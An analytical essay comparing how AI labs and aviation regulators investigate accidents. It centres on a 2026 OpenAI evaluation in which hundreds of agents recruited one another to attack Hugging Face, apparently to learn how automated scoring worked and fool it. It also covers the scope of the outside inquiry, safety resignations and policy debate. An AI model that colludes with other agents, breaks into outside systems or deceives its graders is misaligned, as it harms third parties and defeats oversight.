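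Incident counts can't show whether the laboratories are getting more dangerous, because nobody outside knows how many tests they run. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents for these exercises. About 1,200 used the message board and about 700 joined the attack. The agents recruited one another, so the 700 weren't independent failures. It might be better to count them as one failure, but OpenAI hasn't published how many similar evaluations it ran. A company that discloses its incidents will also look worse than one that keeps quiet. The incidents can show that particular controls failed, but they can't give a failure rate to compare with aviation's.

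### The inquiry beside an air accident investigation

Two people from METR and one from Redwood Research carried out the outside inquiry. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes the terms they worked under as well as their findings, so their inquiry can be compared with the NTSB's.

| | METR and Redwood at OpenAI | NTSB after an air accident |
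|---|---|---|
| Who starts the inquiry | OpenAI invites the investigators | The law gives the board the job |
| Who sets its scope | OpenAI chose the dates; its own response and planned remedies were out of scope | The board |
| How investigators get evidence | OpenAI provides it | The board can inspect, test and issue subpoenas |
| Who controls publication | OpenAI could redact anything non-public | The board |
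| What happens to remedies | Not assessed | The board makes recommendations and tracks the replies, but can't enforce them |

The investigation's most important limit was its scope, which OpenAI set as the period from 26 June to 13 July. This excluded the first signs in May and the week in which OpenAI failed to realise that its own agents were responsible. The investigators studied why agents joined the attack but could not study why people had let the run continue on 27 June. An aviation inquiry with the same limits would explain what MCAS did without examining how Boeing had rated the hazard. OpenAI's own report also concentrated on technical lessons, and the company said it was still reviewing how it responds to such incidents.

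Even with those limits, the inquiry was useful because it pointed to a different motive from the one OpenAI gave. OpenAI wrote that the agents were looking for solutions online. Wijk and colleagues concluded that within hours the agents already had a way to produce correct answers. In their account, the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scoring worked, because they believed it would check how they had got their answers and they wanted to fool it. As far as the investigators could tell, OpenAI had never set up that check. Hiding the answers better would not, by itself, remove this motive.

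The investigators took no fee, though they used about $400,000 worth of free computing from OpenAI. They wrote that OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions except where the report noted it. They also admitted worrying that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in future, and that this influenced some of their drafting and redaction decisions, though they stood by their conclusions. An official body with legal powers has less reason to worry about this because it doesn't need an invitation.

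The NTSB isn't wholly separate from industry either. It relies on manufacturers' engineers to help establish the facts, because few other people understand the machines. But manufacturers need the board's permission to publish what they learn. In 2024 the board cut off Boeing's access to information from an inquiry after the company discussed it with journalists. At OpenAI, by contrast, the investigators needed the company's agreement to publish.

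One clear advantage of METR's arrangement was speed. The report appeared about six weeks after the attack, whereas the NTSB took 20 months over the Uber crash, and a laboratory may replace its models several times in 20 months. According to The Decoder, METR now wants investigations to have two stages. A narrow first inquiry would quickly establish which models and safeguards were involved. A second, lasting weeks or months, would trace the behaviour to its causes in training and assess whether the developer's remedies would work. Aviation investigators similarly publish a preliminary report about a month after an accident.

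### Robinson, Leike and a defender of speed

During three and a half years at OpenAI, David Robinson helped draft its preparedness framework and oversaw the safety reports for 12 major model launches. He explained his resignation in The Atlantic on 3 October 2026, writing that "the time for trial and error is over," according to The Indian Express.

Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) quotes his argument that iterative deployment finds problems by letting them happen, so it "guarantees periodic failures". He added that the failures grow as the models become more capable. The first point is hard to deny, since nobody can learn from errors without making some. But a company can tolerate regular failures only while they stay small, so whether the method is acceptable depends on the second point.

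Robinson wants laboratories to run like nuclear plants or busy airports, with enough redundancy and slow planning that one person's mistake can't cause a disaster. In People Matters' *Former OpenAI safety employee warns company culture is failing to keep pace*, he says that "we need to look deeper than specific rules or new laws". Wprost's *Ekspert od bezpieczeństwa OpenAI. „Firmy budujące AI są dalece niewystarczająco ostrożne* reports that he describes his former colleagues as clever and hard-working, but says that OpenAI lacks specialists from aviation and nuclear safety.

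OpenAI replied that it keeps its models from becoming more capable than it can safely manage, and that it pauses training or holds models back when it needs to. The record of 2026 supports the claim about pausing, but the rest is harder to reconcile with the events of July, when OpenAI took a week to find out what its agents had done.

Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's work on alignment, complained before Robinson did. When he resigned in May 2024, he said that safety culture and processes had "taken a backseat to shiny products". *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized 'shiny products' over AI safety* (Goldman and Kahn, 2024) reported his departure. His complaint carries some extra weight because he made it two years before the Hugging Face breach, without the benefit of hindsight. According to Mediafax, Jacob Coxon, who had moved from OpenAI to Anthropic, left in September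 2026 and accused both companies of playing with people's lives.

People who resign over safety are unrepresentative of employees. Those who think the company is careful enough tend to stay, and their salaries, shares and confidentiality agreements discourage public comment. The number of critics is therefore weak evidence of what most employees think. Robinson had not run a reactor or an airport, so his view that their methods would transfer to AI is no better informed than that of other AI experts. His account of how a company prepared its safety reports while moving from one launch to the next is stronger evidence, because he saw it himself.

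Calvin French-Owen, an engineer, left OpenAI without a quarrel in 2025 after about a year. In *Reflections on OpenAI* he praised the company's "bias to action". Small groups started projects without asking permission, and others joined if the work looked promising. He helped build Codex, a coding agent that went from the first line of code to public launch in seven weeks. Most nights he worked until 11 or midnight, and five of the team stayed up until four in the morning before the release. He called the pace incredible and considered the launch one of the highlights of his career.

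French-Owen also thought that outsiders underestimated OpenAI's safety work. He said that many people worked on safety, mostly on practical dangers such as abuse, self-harm and biological weapons, but that OpenAI published too little of this work. He believed that everyone he met there was trying to do the right thing.

He and Robinson disagree about whether the speed is good, but they describe much the same company. Since one is an admirer and the other a critic, the facts they agree on are probably right. French-Owen also wrote that work people considered boring or already solved probably wouldn't get done. This would particularly worry a safety engineer, because much of safety engineering is boring, including checking somebody else's code against a list of requirements and following up minor alerts. A company that lets people choose interesting problems will need another way to get this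 work done.

His account has its own bias. He worked on products for about a year, enjoyed it, and left before the incidents of 2026. The seven-week project was also a success, and people rarely write fondly about rushed projects that failed.

Employees may find it harder to speak up in future. On 1 October 2026 it emerged that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers, Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni. The company accused them of passing sensitive information to others, including an outside evaluation group, without following proper procedures. The researchers told the board that they had acted within their duties and that their dismissal was terrible for those who remained, according to Mediafax, citing the Wall Street Journal. Their letter mainly warned that the written reasoning that humans use to check models might become unreadable, and an OpenAI research manager said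 he fully agreed with their recommendations. The company denies dismissing people for raising concerns. Outsiders can't judge who is right without knowing what the researchers shared. But if staff believe the three lost their jobs for talking to evaluators, they will be more cautious with the assessors who are now arriving. Bot Mutiny found no reported link between the dismissals and Robinson's resignation.

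### Rules written after deaths

The industries Robinson holds up as models also learned by trial and error. Tom's Hardware, which supports him, writes that aviation and nuclear power learned about redundancy from disasters, and that their lessons "were written in blood". Hospitals had no federal duty to report accidents like the Therac-25 overdoses until Congress created one in 1990. Engineers had known for decades that relying on a single sensor was dangerous, but Congress changed the law only after the MAX crashes killed 346 people. It gave the FAA more control over the manufacturers' employees who check designs on the agency's behalf, and set penalties for supervisors who interfere with them.

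In the laboratories' defense, AI is young, its accidents have so far been much less deadly than aviation's early ones, and its companies have published embarrassing reports within weeks. AECL never did anything comparable. Robinson, much like Yudkowsky and Soares, answers that some losses of control could be irreversible. The accidents of 2026 can't settle whether that is true, but they show that a company can miss the early signs.

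The two professions differ more clearly in what happens to a lesson afterwards. When regulators changed the rules for the MAX, the new law covered every American manufacturer that relied on the same kind of delegated checking. OpenAI's improvements after July apply only to OpenAI. A rival may read the report and do nothing, and OpenAI itself may do the same once the memory fades. Official inquiries don't guarantee a binding rule either. After the Uber crash, the NTSB asked the federal road safety agency to require developers to submit a safety assessment before testing on public roads, but the agency left these assessments voluntary for years afterwards.

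In September 2026, OpenAI called on Congress to make incident reporting, independent assessment and evaluations before deployment mandatory for everyone, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns*. At a Senate hearing on 30 September, METR's president, Chris Painter, asked for more public information about incidents and about how well safeguards work. Senator Josh Hawley wanted AI developers to face the same liability as the makers of other faulty products. Krishnan (2026) reported in *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After 'Rogue AI' Incident* that the senators reached no agreement on what to do next.

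Not everyone in the industry thinks the accidents call for slower development. Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, which sells most of the chips that the laboratories use, called Dario Amodei's proposal to slow down a "distraction". But he also said that if experiments had become unsafe, "we have to shut the labs down".

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November and have promised to investigate AI companies. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reported on 1 December that it was still unclear what form this would take. A congressional committee can demand internal documents, as the House committee did from Boeing. It could therefore ask what METR's investigators had no mandate to ask, including who decided on 27 June that the run could continue, and what they knew then.
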